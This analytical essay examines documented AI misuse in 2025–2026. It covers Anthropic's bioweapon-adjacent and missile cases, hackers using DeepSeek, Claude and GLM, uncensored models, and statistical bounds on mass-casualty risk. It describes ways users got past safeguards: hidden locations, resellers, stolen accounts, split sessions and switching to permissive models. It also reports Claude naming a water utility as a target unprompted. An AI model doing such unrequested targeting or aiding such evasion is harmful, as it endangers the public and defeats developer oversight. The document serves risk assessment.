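ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) introduced these findings as efforts by "bad actors" that Anthropic had blocked. This overstates the evidence, because Anthropic didn't accuse the scientists of trying to make weapons, and its filters stopped little of the work on poxviruses and toxins. The filters are mainly meant to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds that might become either drugs or poisons.

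The secrecy is not strong evidence of bad intentions either. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the countries where these scientists worked, so they had to hide their location to use it for anything. Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for breaking its regional rules. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

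Some details are more suspicious. The virologists' grant application described civilian research that would take place at a military institute. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in official progress reports. There could be innocent reasons for this, such as commercial secrecy, but scientists can also contribute to a weapons programme without knowing it. Most of the thousands of people who worked in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme thought their research was basic science or defence.

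How much danger AI added is also uncertain. Anthropic's weakest models mostly saved the bird flu researcher some office work. Opus 5 produced much more in an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan of a poxvirus study. But the applicant had access to a laboratory for dangerous viruses and presumably knew how to use it. For people like this, AI speeds up work they can already do. Amodei warned in 2023 about AI filling in steps that its users could not complete themselves, and none of the five cases shows that.

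Anthropic concludes that the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat, but that only verified users should have access to the most capable biological tools. Such a rule would favor Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, because nobody can check the identity of everyone who downloads an open-weight model. Restricting access proved difficult in the virologists' case. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's operator was back within days and changed the service to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic doesn't name those models, so it isn't known whether any were open-weight.

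### Rockets, drones and targeting software

The same report covers six cases of work connected with conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni case is the most relevant to the vulnerable-world hypothesis, because it involved a group outside any internationally recognised government that wanted weapons normally made by states.

The group was based in northern Yemen and developing a guided rocket and two longer-range missile systems, one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once. One wrote code for the guidance system, another did research and a third checked the code. The members hid the purpose of the work and spread it over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

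The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours members returned to Claude to ask why the rocket had not worked. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever had a usable weapon. It banned their accounts, but by then they had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the group belonged to the Houthi movement, which controls most of northern Yemen. The Houthis have been firing missiles at Israel, over 1,500 kilometres away, since 2023, with extensive help from Iran. If this was a Houthi project, AI would mainly have made the movement less dependent on foreign engineers rather than given it a new kind of weapon. If a separate group was responsible, the attempt is more alarming, but the failed test suggests that software was not the only obstacle. In all the cases where people worked directly on weapons, Anthropic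 found that they already had relevant expertise and access to the hardware.

In one of the Russian cases, a small freelance team began work on a swarm of attack drones in May 2026. Claude wrote much of the software, which the team tested in simulation and loaded onto real circuit boards. The design let a small language model on board the drone choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. The team claimed to have Russian state funding, which Anthropic couldn't verify. There is no sign that the swarm ever flew.

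A military researcher in China used Claude to build software that ranked an opponent's air defences as targets, then changed its default scenario to 12 sites in Taiwan. Another user drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. The remaining Chinese and Russian cases involved intelligence on microwave weapons and a scheme to get around European trade controls. In a surveillance case, an Iran-linked user had Claude collect public data on US warships and recommend targets.

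Most of this work was for armed forces or their suppliers, which employ engineers and would have continued it without Claude. It is evidence that AI can save labour in weapons development, but weaker evidence that one person or a small group can now do what used to take an army. An attack by a state's own forces would not count as mass-casualty misuse anyway.

### How close any attack came to 100 deaths

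The tracker records just over 70 deaths in total, so no single attack on its list can have reached the threshold of 100. The death toll of the New Delhi explosion, apparently the deadliest attack, was roughly a seventh of that threshold. If the list is reasonably complete, this is good evidence for the claim that there have been no attacks of that size.

The tracker is probably incomplete for Nigeria. Boko Haram has killed far more than 70 people since 2023, so the tracker must leave out most of its attacks. In September 2024, suspected Boko Haram fighters killed more than 100 villagers in Mafa, in Yobe State, by some counts. Nobody has publicly linked AI to that massacre. But if the group used AI as routinely as Juelich's interviewees say, AI may have contributed to an attack of this size without anyone outside the group knowing. We can therefore say only that no case has been documented.

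Such a discovery would matter less for Bostrom's hypothesis than it might seem. Boko Haram was sending hundreds of armed men to massacre villagers long before chatbots existed. Using AI to make one of its raids somewhat deadlier would meet the definition of mass-casualty misuse, but it wouldn't show that AI gives great destructive power to people who lacked it.

A clear case could still plausibly come from a conventional attack. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, the defence analyst Ryan Brobst compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five people by his count, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. That seems right for planning, but a bomb the size of the one in Oklahoma City also takes thousands of pounds of material, which a chatbot can't supply. Bartkus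 killed only himself, even though he had AI, an accomplice and months to prepare.

The table lists the main cases by severity. Death counts exclude the attackers, and a model is labelled "closed" even if the user got around its safeguards.

| Case | Outcome | Deaths | Injuries | AI used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boko Haram, about 2023 to 2025 | Many attacks, with an unknown contribution from AI | Unknown | Unknown | Closed models, plus Meta AI and DeepSeek, whose makers also publish open weights |
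| New Delhi, November 2025 | Car explosion | More than 12 | More than 20 | ChatGPT (closed) |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Shooting | 8 | 27 | ChatGPT (closed) |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | Shooting | 2 | 6 | ChatGPT (closed) |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Vehicle explosion | 0 | 7, all minor | ChatGPT (closed) |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Car bomb | 0 | 4 | Unnamed chat application |
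| Montreal, August 2026 | Arrest before any attack | 0 | 0 | Not disclosed |
| Yemen, 2026 | Rocket test, apparently failed | None known | None known | Claude (closed) |
| Russian drone swarm, 2026 | Software tested in simulation and on circuit boards | None known | None known | Claude (closed), plus an unnamed small model for the drones |
| Five biological cases, 2026 | Research, with no known intent to harm | None known | None known | Claude (closed), plus unnamed models in one case |

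## How much misuse came from open-weight models, and how much goes unrecorded?

Most documented cases of hacking, propaganda and violence in which investigators know the AI model involve closed models. Offenders who make sexual images of children, by contrast, prefer open ones. These cases can't reliably show what share of misuse involves each kind, because the developer of a closed model can record every request, while the developer of an open-weight model gets no record of its use on private hardware. If investigators are several times more likely to find misuse of closed models, open-weight models could account for most misuse while appearing in few cases. Files that careless hackers left exposed suggest that hackers still used closed models more up to the summer of 2026, but these files come from only a handful of attackers. Even a complete count wouldn't show how much misuse open weights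 caused, since many people who used an open-weight model could have used a closed one.

### What each kind of record shows

Most records of misuse are better at showing harm than at showing which model contributed to it.

| Record | What it shows well | What it misses | Models it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports | Users' actual requests, sometimes over months | Other companies' models, undetected users and unpublished cases | Closed, very strongly |
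| Servers that attackers left exposed | The attacker's tools, including failed attempts | Careful attackers | Closed, probably slightly |
| Complaint statistics, such as the FBI's | Victims and money lost | The model, and AI use that victims didn't notice | Neither, because they rarely identify a model |
| Hotlines, such as the IWF and NCMEC | Finished images, and reports from companies | Images that stay private, and usually the model | Hosted models, where companies do the reporting |
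| Court files | Seized devices, witnesses and chat records | People who are never caught | Closed, where a company can supply the chats |
| Incident databases | Many kinds of case in one place | Cases that journalists and researchers miss | Whatever the original sources favour |

The 832 accounts that Anthropic analysed were all Claude accounts, so the figures could not include any criminal use of open-weight models. Claude appears in so many of the known hacking and weapons cases partly because Anthropic publishes so much about its own users.

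Closed developers' records have gaps too. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI described a grey market of Chinese resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide who is using American models. Their advisory is mainly about Chinese companies copying those models' abilities, but hackers use resellers as well. Others use stolen accounts, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The developer still receives the requests, but they seem to come from a reseller or an innocent company.

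Court files depend on similar records. If the Tumbler Ridge killer had used a downloaded model instead of ChatGPT, investigators would have needed to find the conversations on her own computer.

Incident databases can add errors. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported one firm's estimate that Chinese state-linked hackers had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. The firm's researchers couldn't always identify which model the hackers had used. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) is an AI-generated database entry based on press coverage of that estimate. Its summary attributes the whole increase to DeepSeek and extends the claim to independent hackers. Other outlets reprinted Bloomberg's story, including Deccan Chronicle, as *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), so someone counting articles could mistake one estimate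 for several.

### An attacker who chose DeepSeek

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, published one of the most detailed cases involving an open-weight model. A Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai connected DeepSeek to an agent program and sent it orders through the messaging app Telegram. In a session in May, DeepSeek found a server with a known flaw but could not break in because of the server's settings. It then compared ten families of software and chose a more widely used program, which ran on about 25,000 exposed servers in China. It sampled roughly 100 of them and found three running vulnerable versions, but their settings also blocked the attack.

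DeepSeek's open-weight model did in minutes work that Unit 42 estimates would have taken a person hundreds of hours, but it didn't fully compromise any target. The hacker had more success with conventional methods, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 found signs that the hacker had also used Codex, OpenAI's closed coding agent, in the folders where they developed attacks. The hacker had limited what Codex stored on the machine, so Unit 42 couldn't establish whether Codex helped with the successful attacks.

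The hacker also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, and tested Claude Code. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks the hacker probably chose DeepSeek because it was the most permissive.

But the hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own online service rather than on private hardware, so DeepSeek could have monitored the requests and cut the hacker off. Unit 42 doesn't report that DeepSeek did either. The important factor here was how strictly each company policed its service, and the hacker could have done the same thing if DeepSeek had never published its weights.

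### Other hacking cases with a known model

In October 2026, the security firm CrowdStrike described four hacking groups active between May and August. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a report in *WIRED*, says they mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. One group compromised at least 15 organisations while targeting Argentine healthcare. Another, which was Chinese-speaking and relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, broke into government targets in Brazil and Colombia. The other two groups were less skilled but also compromised several targets. The attackers almost always used older models.

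The estimate that Chinese attacks had doubled came from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm. TeamT5 had obtained scripts and logs that showed state-linked hackers using DeepSeek throughout their operations, according to *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. One group used DeepSeek to write attack code, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek.

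If attacks exactly doubled and AI caused all of the growth, half of the current attacks would not have happened without it. But the story gives neither the number of attacks nor the starting date. Chinese agencies might also have ordered more attacks for political reasons at the same time as their hackers were adopting AI. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) has a similar figure, an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025. That figure covers attacks by groups that use AI, and some of those attacks would have happened without it.

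In June 2025, Fancy Bear, a Russian state hacking group also known as APT28, used malware called LAMEHUG against Ukrainian government targets. The malware sent requests to a model on Hugging Face and ran the commands it got back, according to *Cybercrime in the age of AI*, a 2026 report from the security firm ThreatDown. VPNCentral's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025* identifies the model as Qwen2.5, one of Alibaba's open-weight models. The model helped survey the infected computers and collect documents, which ordinary malware can also do. Generating new commands makes such a program harder for antivirus software to recognise, so the model probably helped more with hiding the malware than with stealing documents.

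The clearest recent example of a successful attack using an open-weight model came in October 2026. *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that a single attacker broke into a US logistics company and two insurance companies within five days. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker used a customised version of GLM, Z.ai's open-weight model. The attacker guided the AI closely, pausing between bursts of activity to improve the method. In the third break-in, the attacker decrypted stored passwords, moved to other systems and stole more credentials within 74 minutes. By then, a skilled hacker using an open-weight model could evidently do serious damage to companies, although CrowdStrike also said that good basic security would have made it possible to detect and stop such attacks.

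| Case | Main models | How the attacker reached the open-weight model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fancy Bear, June 2025 | Qwen2.5 | Hugging Face's online service | Malware used against Ukrainian government targets |
| Hacker in Zhuhai, May 2026 | DeepSeek, with signs of Codex | DeepSeek's online service | No full compromise by the AI; some successes by conventional methods |
| CrowdStrike's four groups, May to August 2026 | Largely Claude, some DeepSeek | Not disclosed | At least 15 organisations compromised by one group alone |
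| Chinese state-linked groups, reported August 2026 | DeepSeek and other open-weight models, some Claude | Not disclosed | Attacks reportedly more than doubled |
| Attacks through Apereo's login software, October 2026 | Probably a customised GLM | Not disclosed | Three companies compromised |

In both cases where it is publicly known how the attacker accessed the model, the attacker used an online service. Such cases may be more likely to be discovered because online services leave traces that investigators can follow. Many other attackers may run models privately, but we can't tell how many from these two cases.

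Some attackers also combine open and closed models. Deepwatch, a security firm, describes suspected Chinese state hackers who used DeepSeek V4-Pro to reason about an attack and Claude Code to carry out the commands. Their targets included government systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes another campaign that combined DeepSeek with a second commercial model. Any estimate of the open-weight share of misuse depends partly on an arbitrary choice between counting every operation that used an open-weight model and counting only those that relied on one entirely.

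### Why recovered logs favour closed models

In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published a study of prompt logs that attackers had accidentally exposed. The attackers, who ranged from novices to experts, had used AI to write malicious software, run scams and look for flaws. Axios reported on the findings and concluded that hackers were working with "mostly closed AI models".

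The study can't establish whether that is true. Talos collected the files that tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on a user's computer. These tools normally send requests to models in the cloud and keep a local history in a recognisable form. Searching for these histories mainly finds people who use these tools. Someone who runs an open-weight model with different software may leave a different kind of file, or none.

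Finding an attacker's whole server allows a fairer comparison, because investigators can see several tools side by side. Unit 42 and CrowdStrike both had this kind of access. The hacker in Zhuhai used mainly DeepSeek, while the models on the four groups' servers were largely versions of Claude. The young hacker in Ethiopia, whose files OALABS examined, also used closed models. Closed models were more common among these six attackers, which is some evidence that they were more common in hacking generally.

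The evidence is weak because six is a tiny sample and all six were careless. An attacker who takes the trouble to run a model privately may also be better at protecting a server, and so less likely to be in the sample. Which models turn up also depends on who is looking. A firm in Taiwan sees many Chinese hackers who use DeepSeek, while Anthropic sees only people who use Claude.

### How missing cases could reverse the shares

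Suppose, for example, that hackers carry out 1,000 AI-assisted attacks, 600 with open-weight models and 400 with closed ones. Investigators record one in five of the closed-model attacks (80) but only one in thirty of the open-weight attacks (20). Open-weight models would then account for 20% of the recorded attacks, even though hackers used them in 60% of all attacks.

To correct the recorded ratio of open-weight to closed cases, we would multiply it by the recording gap, which is how many times more likely investigators are to record a closed-model case than an open-weight one. The next table applies this correction to a record in which 20% of cases involve open-weight models.

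| Recording gap | True share of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 20% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 60% |
| 10 | 71% |

Nobody has measured the gap, and it varies by source. It is very large in Anthropic's reports, which mostly cover Anthropic's own models, but may be fairly small for servers that attackers left exposed. For the public record as a whole, a fourfold gap seems plausible, which would mean that a recorded open-weight share of 20% is really about half.

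The same correction would barely change some other conclusions. The number of people killed in an attack doesn't depend on which model the attacker used, and a very large attack would be hard to hide. But investigators might never discover that AI had contributed, especially if the attacker's computer was destroyed.

### Twenty-two million downloads

Since private use is hard to see, some researchers count the models that people could be using. In July 2026, ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face whose creators labelled them "uncensored" or something similar. Users had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. The number of new ones published per quarter roughly tripled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

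Uncensored models are clearly easy to find, but we can infer little about the number of crimes from the number of downloads. People also use these models for fiction, sexual role-play between adults, security research and questions that cautious models refuse unnecessarily. One person may download a dozen models and barely use them, and an automated system may download the same model every time it starts. If one download in 10,000 led to a crime, 22 million downloads would mean 2,200 crimes, but if one in a million did, they would mean 22, and we can't tell from the download count which rate is closer to the truth.

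The number of models is also hard to interpret. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 collections of files on Hugging Face connected with removing safeguards. Only 3,471 contained original uncensored models, while 8,164 contained compressed copies, which run on cheaper hardware. The copies make the models available to more people, but they aren't new models. The study also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, which suggests demand, though many of those projects may be harmless.

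An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), counted 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. A few models are far more popular than the rest, so the average is misleading. Even the tenth most downloaded, a programming assistant called StarChat-β, had about 2.6 million downloads. The three studies used different definitions and search methods, so the differences between their counts don't show a trend.

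Download counts can also understate misuse. A criminal can download a model once, use it to write thousands of fraudulent messages, and pass it on without going through Hugging Face again. The figure of 22 million is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for criminal use.

Internet scans provide another partial view. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, researchers looked for computers running Ollama, a free program for using AI models on one's own hardware. They found about 175,000 machines in 130 countries over 293 days, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*, and 23,000 of them accounted for most of the activity. About half could run code or connect to other systems. The researchers said in a news story carried by LexisNexis that they found hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed a model's safeguards.

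Hundreds is a small fraction of 175,000, but the scan could find only machines that their owners had left reachable from the internet. Some of those owners may be victims, since strangers can use an exposed machine without permission. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, compared the situation to an iceberg. That is a fair description of how much is hidden, but nobody knows how much of the hidden part is criminal.

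### What criminals pay for

ThreatDown examined several services that advertise themselves as criminal AI and found that most are a mainstream model with a new name, resold access to one, or a scam that delivers nothing. Models that criminals had trained from scratch were extremely rare. The services used technology from companies including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

The names of such services can therefore mislead investigators. If a fraudster admits to using WormGPT, one of the oldest of these brands, the case may look like misuse of a model built for crime when the answers came from an ordinary commercial one. The developer of that commercial model might have a record of every request without knowing that a criminal service sent it.

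The market for these services also suggests that free uncensored models haven't met every criminal's needs. GhostGPT, for example, charges $50 a week. ThreatDown argues that criminals will find it easy to choose a free model that runs offline and leaves no records with a provider. That is plausible for people with the skill and hardware to run a good one. Others may pay because resold access is more convenient or the model behind it is better, and some are being cheated.

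### What open weights add when closed models are available

The marginal risk of an open-weight model depends on what its user would have done without it. In many of the recorded crimes, it seems the user would have turned to a closed model. CrowdStrike's four groups had working access to Claude. One of TeamT5's Chinese groups used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems, and a company selling hacking software used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. In early 2026, according to ThreatDown, an attacker with no experience of industrial systems used Claude and GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations. Claude identified a water utility's control system as a target without being asked, although the attempt on the utility failed.

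Without open-weight models, most of these attacks could have gone ahead unchanged. An attacker who used DeepSeek might have lost some time or money by switching to Claude, but that loss is smaller than the harm of the attack. The number of attacks involving open-weight models, even if we knew it, would therefore overstate their marginal risk.

Open weights can still give attackers advantages that a closed model can't easily match, including lower prices. CrowdStrike concluded in its report on the four groups that the main obstacle to larger AI-run campaigns was the budget for tokens, according to *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026). At the prices in AISI's simulated network attack, the budget for ten attempts with Claude Opus would pay for about 700 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far in the attack. Attackers who use stolen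 accounts don't benefit from the lower price, because someone else is paying.

The strongest open-weight models may be too expensive to offer this advantage. TeamT5 had seen no attack involving Kimi K3 by late August 2026 and believed that hackers found it too costly to run. But Kimi K3's weights had been public for only about a month, so the absence of attacks was weak evidence about what hackers would do later.

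Private use also means that no company can close an account or warn the police. This probably matters most for crimes that take months to prepare, because a closed model's developer would have many chances to notice them. It matters less for a hacker who needs an account for a single afternoon.

Some uses are possible only with the weights. The attacker who probably used a customised GLM may have adapted it for hacking, and makers of deepfake models adapted image models to produce deepfakes. ThreatDown reports that the newest AI malware can carry a model and run it on the victim's computer. Hugging Face could have cut off LAMEHUG's access to Qwen, but no company can cut off model access for malware that never contacts a service. Such a model has to be small enough to run on an ordinary machine, which currently limits its abilities.

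### What happens as closed models get stricter

Attackers have less reason to use an open-weight model while closed ones answer most of their requests. Cisco Talos found that safeguards gave little protection in the cases it examined. But it also describes a Spanish-speaking criminal who spent a long time trying to get help from a model that kept refusing, then switched to an uncensored one that did the work quickly. In at least one case, the criminal's agent later copied a database with records on more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets.

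Other cases fit this pattern. The hacker in Zhuhai apparently settled on DeepSeek after finding Western models less useful. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said Chinese hackers wanted Western models but had to work harder to get around their safeguards. The virologists' platform that moved its biology questions to more permissive models may be another example, if those models were open-weight.

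Suppose 100 attackers start with closed models, and safeguards stop some of them. Half of those stopped switch successfully to an open-weight model, and the other half give up.

| | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers whom closed models stop | 10 | 80 |
| Attackers still using closed models | 90 | 20 |
| Attackers who switch to open-weight models | 5 | 40 |
| Total still active | 95 | 60 |
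| Open-weight share of the total | 5% | 67% |

In this example, the marginal risk of open-weight models rises from 5 attackers to 40, although the models haven't changed. Stricter safeguards are still worth having because they reduce the total from 95 to 60, but that is only half the reduction they would achieve if nobody could switch. The real share of attackers who switch is unknown. It probably depends on their skill and determination, and on how much worse the open-weight model is.

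That last condition was already changing by late 2026. The attackers CrowdStrike described mostly used older closed models, which open-weight models can most easily match. In AISI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking, so an open-weight model may now be the strongest one available to an attacker who can't get past the restrictions on Mythos.

Many attackers would have to run Kimi K3.1 Pro through a hosting company. A host that monitors its customers could record and stop some of this misuse, as OpenAI did with the hacker's account, but attackers can move to a host that doesn't. Misuse that shifts to open-weight models would disappear from the records of the companies that publish the most about it. If Anthropic and OpenAI report fewer attacks in 2027, their safeguards may be working, attackers may have moved to models these companies can't monitor, or both.

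## What can years without a mass-casualty attack show?

In the 3.4 years since Meta released Llama 2, no attack with a documented contribution from AI has killed 100 people. This is strong evidence against the view that AI would lead to about one such attack a year, but very weak evidence against one every ten years. Most experts on biological weapons expected catastrophes to be far rarer than that, so this period has hardly tested their forecasts. The evidence is weaker still if dangerous models appeared only recently, if attackers need years to prepare, or if investigators miss AI's role.

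### From zero attacks to a ceiling on the rate

Suppose mass-casualty attacks happen at random, at a steady average of one a year. The chance of no attack on any given day is then about 364/365. A year without an attack requires 365 such days in a row, so its probability is about (364/365)^365, or 37%. For a rate of *r* attacks a year, the chance of no attack in *T* years is very close to e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. At one attack a year, the chance of 3.4 years without an attack is e^(−3.4), or about 3%.

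To get a ceiling on the rate, we can run this calculation backwards and find the rate that would make so long a period without an attack only 5% likely. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, *rT* must be about 3, so the ceiling is about 3/*T*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general formula for any confidence level. For 3.4 years, the ceiling is 0.7 attacks a year at 90% confidence, 0.9 at 95% and 1.4 at 99%.

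The result depends heavily on when exposure to capable enough models began. The table uses three possible starting points.

| Start of exposure | Years to December 2026 | 95% ceiling on attacks per year | Chance of no attack at a rate of one a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 3% |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Kimi K3's weights, July 2026 | 0.36 | 8 | 70% |

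If only models as good as Kimi K3 matter, the record so far is compatible with as many as eight mass-casualty attacks a year. Nobody seriously believes the rate is that high, but the months without an attack since July are too few to rule it out. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 lowers the maximum only to about 0.75 a year.

Years without a mass-casualty attack can put a ceiling on the attack rate, but they don't show how far below that ceiling the rate is. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on counting records in large databases, points out that an empty sample shows only that matches are too rare to turn up in a sample of that size. The same problem arises with new medical treatments. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with a classic warning that zero observed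 events don't imply zero risk. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can be fairly confident that the death rate is below 3%, but it could easily be 1%.

An estimate also requires an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. The mathematician Laplace proposed a rule that treats every possible yearly probability as equally likely at the start. After three years without an attack, his rule gives a 20% chance of one in the fourth. But it gives 50% before any observations, so the 20% depends heavily on the starting assumption.

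### Comparing two expectations

Years without a mass-casualty attack favor one hypothesis over another if they were more probable under the first. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Your updated odds are the odds you gave before seeing the evidence, multiplied by this ratio.

| Attacks per year | Roughly one every | Chance of none in 3.4 years |
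|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 months | 0.004% |
| 1 | year | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 71% |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 93% |

The absence of a mass-casualty attack since July 2023 was about 28 times more probable at a rate of 0.02 attacks a year than at a rate of one a year. Someone who thought then that the two rates were equally likely should now be 97% confident in the lower one. Even someone who had favoured the higher rate by ten to one should now favour the lower rate by almost three to one.

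The likelihood ratio between rates of 0.1 and 0.02 attacks a year is only 1.3. A person who began with even odds would now be 57% confident in the lower rate. At this pace, it would take about 37 years without an attack to reach odds of 20 to 1. Yet the practical difference between these rates is large, since the higher one means ten attacks a century instead of two.

The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts are harder still to test. Its median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028, or 1.5% with more capable AI. If these were yearly rates over the last 3.4 years, the chance of no such epidemic would be 99% at the lower rate and 95% at the higher one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.04, which would raise someone's confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 51%. A ratio of 20 would take about 250 years without such an epidemic.

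The institute's 2026 survey, which used a much lower threshold, implied about a 15% chance of an AI-driven event by 2031, or roughly 3% a year. At that rate, there would be a 90% chance of no such event in a period as long as the one since Llama 2.

The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that models like Llama 2 would cause an attack every year or so. But none of the best-known warnings of 2023 predicted this. Amodei forecast a capability rather than an attack, Seger and colleagues did not say how often attacks would occur, and Gopal and colleagues wrote mainly about future models. The record is at most weak evidence against the view that one enormous attack will occur over several decades, or that the dangerous models arrived this summer.

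### Changing the assumptions one at a time

The basic calculation assumes a steady rate, immediate exposure, no preparation time and perfect detection, all four of which are doubtful. The next table shows how changing these assumptions affects the 95% ceiling. Exposure begins with the release of Llama 2 unless stated otherwise.

| Assumption | Ceiling on attacks per year |
|---|---|
| Steady rate, with every case recognised | 0.9 |
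| The rate doubles every year | 2.3 by now |
| The rate doubles every six months | 4.2 by now |
| Exposure began in late 2025 | about 3 |
| Attackers need two years to prepare | 2.1 |
| Investigators recognise AI's role in half of cases | 1.8 |
| Exposure began with DeepSeek R1, attackers need one year, and investigators recognise half of cases | nearly 7 |

The first doubt is whether the rate has been steady, given how much the models have improved. If it has changed, the ceiling of three applies to the total number of attacks expected over the whole period. If the rate has doubled every year, more than half of that total falls in the last twelve months, and the earlier years without an attack add little information about the current rate.

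The rate can rise in several ways. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which considers how wars between smaller powers could affect terrorism, splits the expected harm into the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the severity of each success. Of the three, it predicts a rise in the success rate with the most confidence. Smaller changes also compound, so if all three doubled, the expected harm would increase eightfold.

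In a simpler example, Literary Hub's *What the rise of AI powered weapons reveals* cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills to create a new pathogen, and argues that if ChatGPT raised this number to 300,000, a bioterrorist attack would become ten times as likely. That holds only if the newcomers are as likely as the original 30,000 to try and to succeed. People who depend on a chatbot would probably succeed less often, but they might be more willing to try, since long scientific training may screen out some people who want to kill.

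Exposure may also have begun much later than July 2023. Volunteers who used Llama 2 to look for a pandemic virus didn't get all the information they needed. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a forecast on the website GreaterWrong, predicted that AI would become able to help novices acquire and deploy biological weapons in late 2025. If that was right for the best closed models, open-weight models would have followed some months later. The relevant exposure to models without safeguards might then be only about half a year, which would raise the ceiling to six attacks a year.

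Preparation time matters most for the worst weapons. Bartkus researched explosives in January 2025 and set off his bomb in May, so the delay for conventional attacks may be only a few months. Aum Shinrikyo began trying to make biological weapons in 1990, five years before it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. If a similar group had started work when DeepSeek R1 came out and needed even two years, it would still be preparing. AI might shorten the preparation, but the first few years after a new capability appears will look peaceful whether or not anyone is planning to use it.

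The last doubt is whether investigators would detect AI's role in an attack. If they recognise it in only half of the attacks where AI contributed, 3.4 years without a recorded mass-casualty attack involving AI provide only as much evidence as 1.7 years with full detection. Conventional attacks sometimes kill more than 100 people. Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel in October 2023, and gunmen killed more than 140 at a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024. Neither attack can be on Tech Against Terrorism's list of AI cases, because the deaths on that list total just over 70. There is no public evidence that AI helped with either attack, but investigators might not have found it if it had.

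AI's role in an attack can stay hidden for years, as the case of Boko Haram shows. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that former members interviewed in 2025 and 2026 said the group had begun using AI years earlier. The study became public only in July 2026. According to *the handler was the app*, an account of that study, fighters who practised motorcycle jumps on AI's advice went on to capture the base they were preparing to attack. Without the interviews, that assault would have looked like one planned without AI. The true number of AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks may therefore already be above zero.

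### Chemical and biological attacks before chatbots

The most serious forecasts concern chemical and biological weapons, and the record of attacks with them is much longer. In 1984, followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made more than 700 people ill, but nobody died. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero. The list leaves out people the police caught before they released anything.

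In the fifty years before ChatGPT, no non-state group is known to have killed 100 outsiders in a chemical or biological attack. (Cyanide killed most of the roughly 900 people who died at Jonestown in 1978, but they were members of the sect.) By the rule of three, fifty years without such an attack give an upper limit of 0.06 attacks a year, or about one every 17 years. This limit is much tighter than 3.4 years can provide, but it applies to a world without capable AI.

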